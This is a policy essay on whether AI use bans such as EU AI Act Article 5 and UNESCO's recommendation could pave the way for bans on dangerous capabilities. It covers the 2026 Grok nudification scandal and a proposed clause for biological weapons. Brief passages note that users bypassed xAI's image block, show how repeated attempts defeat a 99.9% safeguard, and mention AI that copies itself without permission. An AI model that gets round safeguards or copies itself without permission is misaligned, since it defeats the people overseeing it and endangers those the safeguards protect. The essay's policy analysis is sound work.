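The first law may change people's attitudes. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote may reasonably guess that it is dangerous because it is illegal. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest where people do not already have firm views, which could help campaigners on a subject as technical as AI. But what voters learn from a law depends on what they think it is for, as he explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*. They might conclude from a ban on social scoring that AI is dangerous and governments should limit it, or they might equally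 conclude that AI is fine as long as the wrong people don't abuse it. Opponents of capability bans already hold the second view.

A law can also make the next one easier to carry out. Volokh's example is gun registration, which gives the police a list of homes to search if the government later confiscates guns. The AI equivalent would be a record of who owns large stocks of chips, who is training large models and what those models can do. Bans on social scoring or live facial recognition don't create such a record, but reporting laws like California's create part of one. Through this mechanism, a modest transparency law helps a later capability ban more than a strict use ban does.

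Frustration with enforcing a ban on a use may be the most direct route to a ban on a capability. Volokh argues that when people see others flouting a prohibition, they often support tougher measures to enforce it rather than abandon it. A government that bans the use of AI to make sexual images of children will struggle to catch offenders one at a time, and may then ban any tool that can make such images. This pressure is much weaker for social scoring, because the offender is usually a company or public body that an authority can find and fine.

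Momentum matters because legislators do not know how strong a lobby is and judge it by its record. When the US House of Representatives passed a gun control bill in 1991, supporters celebrated the defeat of a gun lobby that had seemed invincible and looked forward to stricter laws. A use ban would give campaigners this kind of boost if the opponents of a capability ban had fought the use ban and lost. Frontier developers had little reason to fight for social scoring, so its prohibition is almost no evidence of how they would fare when defending their main product.

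Appeals to equal treatment can produce a stranger result. Volokh imagines a court whose judges would reject a broad rule if they voted on it directly, but reach it in two steps. The same could happen in a legislature. Suppose that 100 members are choosing between no ban, a use ban alone, and a use ban together with a capability ban:

| Group | Seats | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
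| Allies of firms that use AI | 30 | No ban | Both bans | Use ban alone |
| Moderates | 25 | Use ban alone | No ban | Both bans |
| Supporters of strict rules | 45 | Both bans | Use ban alone | No ban |

The allies of firms that use AI dislike all bans, but they most dislike a law that restricts their firms and not the developers. A proposal to pass both bans at once fails by 55 votes to 45, but a use ban alone passes by 70 to 30. A proposal to add the capability ban then passes by 75 to 25, because the firms' allies would now rather have the developers restricted too than have only their own firms restricted.

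However, 55 members would still prefer no ban at all, so they could repeal both bans. A reversal is less likely among Volokh's judges because it takes only one who respects precedent to prevent it, whereas legislators don't have a habit of following precedent. It is also doubtful that many business members would vote this way, because firms that use AI would lose access to better models under a capability ban.

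Volokh also points out that people who strongly oppose B have good reason to block A, even if they think A is harmless, and more so if the groups behind A openly want B. Campaigners who say that a use ban will lead to a capability ban therefore make the use ban a little harder to pass. The Global Call puts social scoring and self-copying AI in the same document, so it may lose the support of people who object only to social scoring.

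### Who would lobby for more

A law can change the balance of power without changing anyone's mind. In another of Volokh's examples, half of all voters own guns, and 80% of owners and 25% of non-owners oppose a handgun ban, so the ban fails with 52.5% against. The government then requires costly safety training, fewer people buy guns, and the share of owners falls to 40%. With the same rate of opposition within each group, total opposition falls to 47% and the ban passes.

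Climate researchers have recommended something similar as a strategy. Most economists favour a price on carbon emissions, but the people and businesses it would hurt right away fight it. Jonas Meckling and other Berkeley researchers proposed in 2015 that governments begin with subsidies for clean energy, which create companies that stand to gain from stricter rules. *How to beat the climate crisis?*, a summary from the University of California institute CITRIS, gives their slogan as "carrots buy sticks". Meckling, Sterner and Wagner found in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017) that California and the EU both followed this order and built up business support while clean technology became cheaper.

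*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) lists four barriers that an early policy may lower: high costs, opposition from established interests, weak institutions, and free riding by other countries. A ban on an AI use might strengthen institutions by giving officials some experience of regulating the technology. But it does not lower a developer's cost of forgoing a more capable model or stop other countries from building one.

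A ban on an AI use also creates few companies that would want more bans. Solar firms had something to sell, but nobody earns money from a ban on social scoring. Lawyers and auditors profit more from complicated rules than from flat bans, which leave them less to check. Actors and illustrators are more likely to support further bans, because they gain from bans on copying a person's voice or likeness, have unions to speak for them, and may want wider limits on AI that could replace them.

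A capability ban would directly benefit different firms, including companies that test models, makers of hardware that could verify compliance with a treaty, and perhaps developers behind the frontier, whom a ban would shield from stronger rivals. None of these firms depends on use bans. A government that wanted to copy the climate strategy would do better to fund model testing and verification, and let those industries grow until they lobbied for stricter rules.

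Even a policy that benefits many people may not win enough votes to survive. The Inflation Reduction Act, the US climate law of 2022, subsidised clean energy partly in the hope that Republican districts would defend the subsidies. Fourteen Republican members of Congress urged their leader to keep the tax credits, but all of them later voted for a bill repealing them, according to Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex*. Part of the reason, according to Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, was that people did not connect the new factories with the federal law and few of the workers mobilised to defend it. The material benefits of a use ban are much smaller than those subsidies, so they are unlikely to win many votes for a capability ban.

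Pahle and colleagues also set a useful standard for showing that one policy led to a stricter one and did not merely come before it. A researcher has to identify the barrier to the stricter policy, explain how the first policy lowered it, and show that the stricter policy passed as a result.

### From landmines to nuclear weapons

Three weapons treaties come close to meeting that standard. States agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997, cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives) in 2008, and nuclear weapons in 2017.

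Governments had tried to restrict mines through UN talks in Geneva, but the talks required consensus, so any participant could block a decision. In 1996 Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, and they finished within fourteen months. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the Geneva talks stalled again. Supporters of a nuclear ban went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could authorise negotiations. The success with mines had shown them that a treaty without the major powers was possible and, in their view, worth having.

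Many of the same people worked on the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Groups from the mine campaign helped to form the Cluster Munition Coalition, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons modelled itself on the mine campaign. Austria, Ireland and Mexico pushed for all three treaties. MAG, a mine clearance charity, describes the cluster munitions treaty as inspired by the one on mines. The campaigners also kept their method of talking more about injured civilians than about military balance, and the campaign against autonomous weapons has since adopted it.

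The drafters also reused legal text. In all three treaties, states promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce or stockpile the weapon, or to help anyone else do so. The phrase comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The mine treaty added a duty to help victims, which the later treaties developed. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that governments at the nuclear treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, agreed to set up an international mechanism for victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

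But membership shrank as the weapons became more valuable:

| Treaty | States that joined, at the peak | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | More than 160 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | About 110 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

The treaties banning mines and cluster munitions helped campaigners get a third treaty, which bans nuclear weapons. More than a third of UN members have joined it, but it has not persuaded any nuclear-armed state to disarm. Britain and France, for example, gave up mines and cluster munitions but kept their nuclear weapons. Governments that see frontier AI as a source of military power will probably treat it more like nuclear weapons than like mines.

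The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that the norms against mines and cluster munitions took off partly because the major powers opposed them. A coalition that isn't waiting for the United States to join can refuse to weaken its text. In 1997 the United States wanted an exception for mines in Korea, but the negotiators refused and the treaty went ahead without it. Stigma still had some effect on the United States, which used hardly any anti-personnel mines in the following decades. Middle powers could write a ban on dangerous AI capabilities that is equally free of exceptions, but it would have to rely almost entirely on stigma to restrain companies competing for a very large market.

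All three treaties banned possession from the start, so none of them shows a ban on use developing into a stricter ban, but the history of chemical and biological weapons does. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war but let states make and store them, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. States banned possession of biological weapons 47 years later, in 1972, and of chemical weapons 68 years later, in 1993. Both treaties cite the Protocol. Although the change took decades, this is probably the best historical support for the precedent argument, since a rule on use came first and the major powers eventually accepted the rule on possession.

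### Resistance and decay

Early research on norms focused mostly on the people promoting them. Alan Bloomfield, another political scientist, has since written about "norm antipreneurs", who defend the existing order against a new norm. They often have the easier job because the other side has to prove that change is needed, while they can use all of an institution's vetoes and delays and win if there is a stalemate. In the AI debate, the US government has largely taken this role, as it did at the UN Security Council. A company that asks for more research before any limit is set may have the same effect without opposing the norm.

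Resistance can also begin after a norm seems secure. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the mine treaty, with Poland's exit taking effect on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. The exits look like a small cascade in reverse, since the Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty and Finland followed within weeks.

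Ukraine could not leave so easily, because the treaty does not let a state at war withdraw until the war ends. Global Rift reports that Ukraine instead declared the treaty "suspended", which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, who study how norms disappear, argue that a norm begins to decay when states break it and its defenders fail to punish them. Few of Ukraine's allies wanted to punish it while it was under attack, and the United States had approved sending it anti-personnel mines in November 2024.

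Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest toll since 2020. Yusupov's *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) also reports new threats of cluster munition procurement. The norm has given way where keeping it came to look dangerous, but more than 150 states remain in the mine treaty, and most of them have no hostile neighbour that uses mines.

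Bans on AI uses seem less exposed to this kind of decay, because a ban on social scoring, for example, does not make a country easier to invade. They can still fail for domestic reasons, and ARTICLE 19 notes that some American cities have already reversed their bans on facial recognition. A capability ban would face the same problem as the mine treaty does among countries bordering Russia. If only one of the United States and China joined, it would have a reason to leave from the start.

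## What do the EU AI Act and UNESCO's recommendation forbid?

Campaigners most often cite the use bans in the EU AI Act and UNESCO's recommendation. Whether either text made anyone give up something they wanted depends on its wording.

Article 5 of the Act originally listed eight prohibited practices, which became unlawful on 2 February 2025. García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, explains that these are the practices nobody can use without endangering fundamental rights and EU values. European Commission official Kilian Gross told national governments that the prohibitions were "deliberately narrow" so as not to hinder innovation (*AI Act proposal*, 2021). The draft he presented had only four. Negotiators doubled the number but kept the Commission's approach of giving each prohibition several conditions, all of which a practice must meet to be unlawful.

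### Manipulation, prediction and biometrics

The ban on manipulation shows these conditions most clearly. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it covers only systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. A chatbot that tricks someone into buying a slightly more expensive phone contract probably falls outside the ban, because the harm is too small. Gross gave the example of a video game that adapts to its players in real time to keep them playing until they lose sleep and become anxious.

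A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. The technique doesn't have to be hidden, but the requirement of significant harm still applies. A care robot that coerces old people into following a routine, and harms them psychologically, could break this rule even if they know what it is doing.

The Act also forbids predicting whether a person will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" greatly narrows the ban, so police may still use AI to support an officer's assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime. They may also use software that predicts where crimes will happen rather than who will commit them.

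Nobody, including the police, may build or expand a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. But in AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation*, 21 civil society groups feared that a narrow definition of "database" would let companies such as Clearview AI escape the ban by claiming to store web addresses instead of images.

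Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a leaflet from Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, explains that the ban covers inferences from biometric data such as voice or facial expression, and that tiredness and pain do not count as emotions. An employer may therefore use a camera to detect whether a lorry driver is falling asleep. Emotion recognition is still legal outside work and education, including at borders, where several groups wanted to ban it.

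The Act bans using biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It exempts labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and some categorisation by law enforcement.

### Social scoring

The ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as public bodies. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their personal characteristics, including inferred ones. The ban applies only if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

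A bank that refuses a loan because the applicant failed to repay earlier ones meets neither test, but one that refuses because the applicant quarrels with neighbours probably meets both. Gross described a public authority that uses AI to identify children in need of social care and counts a missed doctor's appointment or a divorce against the parents.

The Commission's draft ban on social scoring covered only public authorities and those acting for them, and only scores of people's "trustworthiness". Negotiators widened the ban by removing both limits before the Act passed.

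No EU country gave every citizen a single score, so the AI Act's ban on social scoring had no such system to abolish, but some welfare agencies scored claimants for their risk of fraud. The AlgorithmWatch statement cites a Danish system that treated "unusual living arrangements" as a warning sign, and a Dutch scandal in which postcodes stood in for traits such as ethnicity. Its signatories asked the Commission to make clear that the ban covers such systems. An agency could reply that it collected the data to check benefit claims, and that an extra inspection of a suspicious claim is proportionate.

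Until a court or regulator rejects that reply, the ban may have ended very little of the scoring that European governments do. Human rights law has a better record of stopping it. In 2020, four years before the Act, a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that flagged people as likely to commit welfare fraud.

### Live facial recognition by police

The prohibition on live facial recognition is the most informative one on the list because many police forces wanted the technology. The Act calls it real-time remote biometric identification, in which software compares the faces or other bodily features of passers-by with a database, without significant delay. The Act forbids only its use for law enforcement in publicly accessible places. The other seven prohibitions also cover selling a system for the banned practice, but this one doesn't, and campaigners worried that European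 firms would develop such systems for export.

Police may still use live recognition, where strictly necessary, for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

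A country must first pass a law that allows these exceptions, and it may allow only some of them or none. The police must then assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. In an emergency they can start without permission, but they must ask for it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete everything.

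Police may use live recognition only in countries that pass a law allowing it, and there the rule works more like a search warrant requirement than a ban.

The Act leaves other uses of the same software lawful. Police can search recorded footage, as they did after the G20 summit in Hamburg. Private companies can scan crowds live if data protection law allows it. The Danish football club Brøndby has done so since 2019 to keep banned fans out of its stadium. Gross said that the Act would treat both uses as "high-risk", a category that brings extra duties. But EU lawmakers have postponed those duties until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

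The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a complete ban on police use of live biometric recognition, but national governments insisted on exceptions and got them. The governments accepted limits and a good deal of paperwork, but not a complete ban on something they wanted to use themselves.

### Armies, laboratories and fines

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that a company selling the same facial recognition system for both police work and national security must still comply. But Article 5 would not prohibit a social scoring system that an intelligence service commissioned purely for national security, or a fully autonomous weapon.

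This exclusion is at least partly due to the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states, so EU lawmakers had little power to regulate it. As a result, governments never had to decide whether to give up AI systems they consider important for their security, and the Act isn't evidence that they would.

The Act's exemption for research before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, such as a trial of emotion recognition on actual pupils. But it does cover training in the laboratory, which many capability bans would have to prevent. Adding superintelligence to Article 5's list of prohibited practices would therefore not ban its development unless legislators also removed this exemption.

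A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe €7 billion, enough to worry an AI developer. Public bodies may face smaller fines or none, because each country decides whether and how much to fine its own authorities. The fines may therefore be weakest for live recognition, where the ban is aimed at the police, and for social scoring, much of which happens in Europe's welfare offices.

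### Enforcement so far

Authorities had barely begun to enforce the prohibitions by the end of 2026. In May, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) said that the rules on enforcement would apply only from 2 August, eighteen months after the bans themselves. Countries were still choosing the responsible authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum gives a different date, August 2025, for when the bans became enforceable. Most governments that the Commission consulted didn't want to change the list of bans yet, partly because they had little experience with it.

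PPC Land (2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority formally warned Myndoor in May, before the August date. Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, made software that analysed workplace chat messages to estimate employees' stress. The authority cited the AI Act and data protection law but did not impose a fine. Article 5 may not cover the product. The Danish agency reads the ban as applying to inferences from biometric data, and the words of a typed message are not normally biometric.

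The Danish agency announced in September that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, in industries including telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The EU's AI Office, which shares enforcement with national authorities, was further behind, and its procedural rules on fines were still a draft in October (Rijo, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, 2026).

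No authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5 by early December 2026. By then, EU lawmakers had also added prohibitions on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. The lack of fines could mean that companies stopped the banned practices in advance, or that nobody has looked hard for violations. After only four months of full enforcement, it's too early to tell.

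### UNESCO's sentence

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* in Paris in November 2021. Campaigners cite its sentence "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", which Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* quoted at the time.

UNESCO's sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance is broader than anything in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, with no list of conditions and no exceptions for police or armies. But it has no penalties, and the recommendation doesn't define either term, so a government can endorse it and deny that its own programme is social scoring or mass surveillance. States apply the text on a "voluntary" basis, according to IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021).

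The news agency also noted that the 193 member states included some known to use AI for this sort of surveillance. China, a member, had one of the largest camera networks in the world. UNESCO made it easy for such governments to agree. Gabriela Ramos, the official who spoke for the recommendation, called the rejected uses invasive and contrary to human rights but did not name any country or company, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*.

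There is little sign that any state ended a surveillance programme because of UNESCO's recommendation, and China kept its surveillance cameras. Governments with such programmes gave up nothing by endorsing the text.

The United States was not one of the 193 states that adopted the recommendation. It had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and rejoined in 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of December 2026. Campaigners who describe the recommendation as a global agreement should mention the US absence, because the country has the most advanced AI developers.

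### A duty to consider a ban

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike UNESCO's recommendation, the convention binds the states that ratify it. They must assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A government could fulfil this duty without banning anything, for example by examining live facial recognition and concluding that it is compatible with human rights. The duty may still help campaigners, who can ask for the assessment and criticise its reasoning. In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) count the convention among the signs of growing support for prohibitions and stress that the United States backed it. The Biden administration signed it, but a signature without ratification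 does not oblige a country to carry out the assessment.

The convention also leaves out most of the hard cases. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it doesn't cover national defence. As with the EU, part of this has a legal reason, because the Council of Europe's founding statute keeps the organisation out of defence. No such rule required the drafters to exempt national security.

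Of these three texts, only UNESCO's sentence has no exception for security, and it is also the only one that can't bind a state.

### What the bans stopped

Some of the practices that Article 5 bans were already illegal, or close to it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that European authorities had used data protection law against several of them. Clearview AI, for example, had scraped faces from the internet to build a huge database, and regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had each fined it at least €20 million before the ban on scraping took effect. The Act makes such cases simpler, but regulators were already treating Clearview's business as unlawful.

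The ban on emotion recognition at work probably cost companies more, because firms were selling such products and employers were buying them, but industry has not fought hard to remove the Act's prohibitions. The Commission asked in 2025 whether to change them and received 547 responses, 150 of them from companies. Most respondents did not ask it to remove any. Some may just have skipped the question, but frontier developers would very likely answer a question about whether they may train their next model.

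The strongest reply to this disappointing record is that the bans set a useful precedent regardless of their size. Before the Act, a government could treat every risk from AI as manageable with audits, warnings and better engineering. Article 5 establishes that a legislature may ban some AI outright. An employer can't make emotion recognition lawful by improving its accuracy or asking staff for consent. Advocates of a capability ban need the same principle, because they think no safeguard is good enough for some systems.

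Randolph and Rotenberg add that banning dangerous products is ordinary policy. American regulators banned lawn darts in 1988 after they had killed a few children, and later banned powdered surgical gloves. These examples are good evidence that technology policy can include prohibitions, but they are a poor guide to which bans are feasible, because no large industry depended on lawn darts and no army wanted them.

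The principle may also be hard to transfer to frontier models. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, argues that red lines belong where the harm is inherent in a system's purpose, so no safeguard would be enough. Social scoring fits this description well, but a frontier model does not because it has no single purpose. To ban one, a legislature would have to accept that an AI system can be too dangerous to build even if everyone involved has a good use for it, which Article 5 has never required anyone to accept.

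## Can the EU's list of prohibited practices be extended to capabilities?

EU lawmakers have already extended Article 5 once. In July 2026 they added two prohibitions on AI that makes sexual images, and whether a system is prohibited depends partly on what it can do. They did this through ordinary legislation, while the review that the AI Act provides for such changes was months late.

### How the list can change

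*Article 112* requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending, and to send its findings to the European Parliament and to the Council, where national governments vote. The Commission confirms in its first review that only legislation can change Article 5, which contains the list, so the most it can do is propose an amendment for Parliament and the Council to pass.

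The Commission has more freedom elsewhere in the Act because it can adopt delegated acts, which are rules that legislators have empowered it to make alone but that Parliament or the Council can block. It can use them to add a use to the high-risk list if that use falls within one of eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It can also use them to change the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

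| What changes | Who can change it | Effect on a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Parliament and the Council, by legislation | Could keep a system off the market |
| High-risk uses | The Commission, by delegated act | Adds duties for systems meant for that use |
| Threshold for systemic risk | The Commission, by delegated act | Changes which models carry extra duties |

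The quicker procedure can therefore add duties but not bans, because the EU treaties limit delegated acts to what *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that amended Article 5, calls "non-essential elements". A decision to ban the sale of a product is hard to describe as non-essential. Adding a capability ban to Article 5 requires a majority in Parliament and the support of most governments.

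### The first review

The Commission was due to finish its first review of the AI Act's bans and high-risk use cases by August 2025. It missed that deadline, and the review was then expected in April 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). The Commission published it on 20 May 2026.

The Commission set two conditions for a new prohibition. A new or emerging practice had to undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under the existing list, and other EU law had to leave a gap. Officials consulted governments and the public, and reviewed 3,791 incidents collected in an OECD database between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. Roughly 750 were close enough to the prohibited practices for officials to compare them with Article 5.

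Slightly more than 10% of those who answered the public consultation wanted new prohibitions. The suggestions the Commission describes concern emotion recognition in migration, addictive design, scams, cloned voices, AI personas in political messaging and sexual deepfakes. None is about frontier models. The closest was a government's suggestion to ban AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, for example against critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing law, including cybersecurity law, seemed to cover the danger, but flagged it for monitoring. Even this proposal was for a use ban, because it depended on what the system was intended to do.

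People who worry about superintelligence may not have noticed the consultation, which was mainly about high-risk systems. Even if they had responded, the Commission's method would have made it hard for them to succeed. Officials set aside incidents that posed only hypothetical risks and had not yet harmed anyone. This makes sense for most consumer products, but advocates of a capability ban usually argue that governments must not wait for the first disaster. The Commission could also have replied that the Act had no gap to fill, because it already has a chapter on powerful models.

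The Commission did not recommend any amendment to the list, but it noted a potential gap for AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. Parliament and the Council had agreed to close that gap thirteen days earlier. Smith's summary in *The Commission reviewed its AI list* (2026), that no amendments are needed yet, is therefore nearly right.

### From the Grok scandal to a new ban

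In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, the chatbot on his social network X. Within days, people were using it to undress real women and girls in photographs. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, estimated that users made at least 6,700 sexual images with it on 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). xAI restricted the feature to paying subscribers, then blocked it for everyone in places where such images are illegal, but AI Forensics found that users could bypass the block. Malaysia and Indonesia cut off access to Grok entirely.

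The Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It admitted in a letter to Sergey Lagodinsky, a politician who signed the Global Call, that it could not use the AI Act's prohibitions. Bertuzzi reported the letter on 11 March.

Supporters of a ban were lucky that the Act was already open for amendment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties. The scandal broke a few weeks later, and 57 members of the European Parliament pushed for a ban. Among the governments, France and Spain championed it, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package unless it included the ban. Eunews (2026) reported the committee vote that followed, Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the date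 of the Council's position, and the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and *AI Act* give the results in the full chamber.

| Date in 2026 | Step | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | The Council adopts a position that includes a ban | | | |
| 18 March | Two parliamentary committees back a ban | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| 26 March | Parliament adopts its negotiating position | 569 | 45 | 23 |
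| 7 May | Parliament and the Council reach a deal | | | |
| 16 June | Parliament approves the final text | 423 | 57 | 174 |
| 29 June | The Council approves it | | | |
| 2 December | The new prohibitions begin to apply | | | |

Lawmakers needed about six months from the first images to the final votes. The original Act took more than three years.

The votes are weak evidence of support for the ban, because members were voting on a package that also postponed the rules on high-risk AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who steered the bill through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and mentioned the ban last. Members who wanted the ban but disliked the delay had a reason to abstain. The governments' threat to block the package is better evidence, since they were prepared to hold up something that businesses wanted. But they gave up little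 by supporting the ban, because no army wanted the technology and xAI had already begun to restrict it.

Michael McNamara, who led the work with Kokalari, said that the EU had "drawn a red line" (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026). The episode supports one version of the precedent argument. Article 5 already had a list, a scale of fines and authorities to impose them, so lawmakers only had to write the new entries. Setting all this up from nothing would have taken longer.

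The ban on nudification apps is also a good example of frustration with enforcement leading to a stricter rule, as Volokh predicted. EU law already had directives against child sexual abuse material and violence against women, but neither stopped people from making the images. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing content after the harm was "not nearly enough", and that the Act now banned the tools. However, the rules that proved inadequate were laws against sexual abuse, which had much deeper public support than any rule about AI.

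### What the new clause catches

The new prohibitions cover child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. Article 5(1a) narrows these prohibitions, which on their own might ban almost any good image generator, since most could produce such images without safeguards.

Under that paragraph, someone who uses an AI system breaks the law only by using it for the purpose of making such material. This is an ordinary use ban. A provider breaks the law by selling a system intended for that purpose, such as a "nudifier" app that undresses people in photographs. But a provider with no such intention can also break it, if three things are true:

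- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user features make the output reasonably foreseeable.
- People can get the output repeatedly, without significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission had already told providers not to release systems that were reasonably likely to be used for a banned practice. The amendment puts a similar idea into law and directs authorities to consider a system's capabilities as well as its sales material.

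It is still not a full capability ban, because a company may release a system that could make these images if the system has adequate safeguards. Lawmakers also stated in the regulation's preamble that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities to generate or manipulate images, which is development that a capability ban would forbid.

The clause could be stricter than it looks, though. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If even the best existing safeguards fail the second test, a provider could install all of them and remain in breach. The clause would then, in effect, ban releasing the capability until someone found a better safeguard. Campaigners want a similar ban on superintelligence, lasting until scientists agree that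 it is safe.

A court might not read it this way. The preamble also calls only for measures that are reasonable for the particular system, and judges can use a preamble to interpret a law but aren't bound by it. While the bill was still in Parliament, heise online's *EU committee backs ban on deepfake-capable AI systems* noted that nobody had settled how providers would prove that their safeguards worked. The Commission's draft guidelines on the new bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

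### The clause rewritten for biological weapons

A similar prohibition for biological weapons might read:

> No provider may sell an AI system that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon if (a) the provider intends it to do so, or (b) the system's capabilities make such help foreseeable and repeatable without major technical changes and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

The part about foreseeability would work well, because leading developers already test their models for this danger, and a company whose own tests had found it could hardly call the help unforeseeable. The preamble's examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output, are also methods developers can use against biological misuse. The part about intention would be almost useless, because developers don't advertise chatbots for making weapons.

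"Help" is hard to measure. An official can see whether a picture shows a recognisable person naked, but cannot easily tell whether a page about growing viruses would help anyone make a weapon, because this depends on what the reader already knows. To prove it conclusively, a tester would have to make the pathogen. Lawmakers would need to replace "substantial help" with a measurable result, such as a score in an uplift study that used harmless laboratory tasks. None of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues studied has such a threshold.

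A safeguard that is good enough for images may also be too weak for weapons. Suppose a safeguard blocks 999 out of 1,000 requests, and a user tries 1,000 times. If the attempts are independent, the user has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of getting through at least once. With a nudifier, success produces one image, and the user has to get past the safeguard again for the next. Someone who wants to make a weapon may need only one good answer. In practice, a provider would probably notice and ban such a persistent user, so the duty to correct misuse would be valuable. But victims often discover intimate images and can report them, whereas the first sign that someone has used a model to make a weapon could be an outbreak.

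Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the problem worse. A provider cannot block someone who runs the model on their own computer, and that person may be able to train away its refusals. It is unclear whether this counts as a "significant technical modification". The preamble also limits a provider's duty to correct misuse to what is reasonable given how it distributed the system, which gives open-source providers more leeway. Lawmakers writing a ban for biological weapons would have to remove that leeway. Removing it might in practice forbid the open release of the most capable models, and developers would fight that much harder than they fought the ban on nudifiers.

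The clause fits some other dangers better, such as AI systems that copy themselves. Whether a system has copied itself to another computer is a factual question that testers can check safely in a closed environment. A ban on selling systems that foreseeably copy themselves without permission would therefore be easier to apply than a ban on selling systems that foreseeably help with weapons. The clause hardly works for superintelligence, because it has to forbid a particular output and superintelligence isn't tied to any single output.

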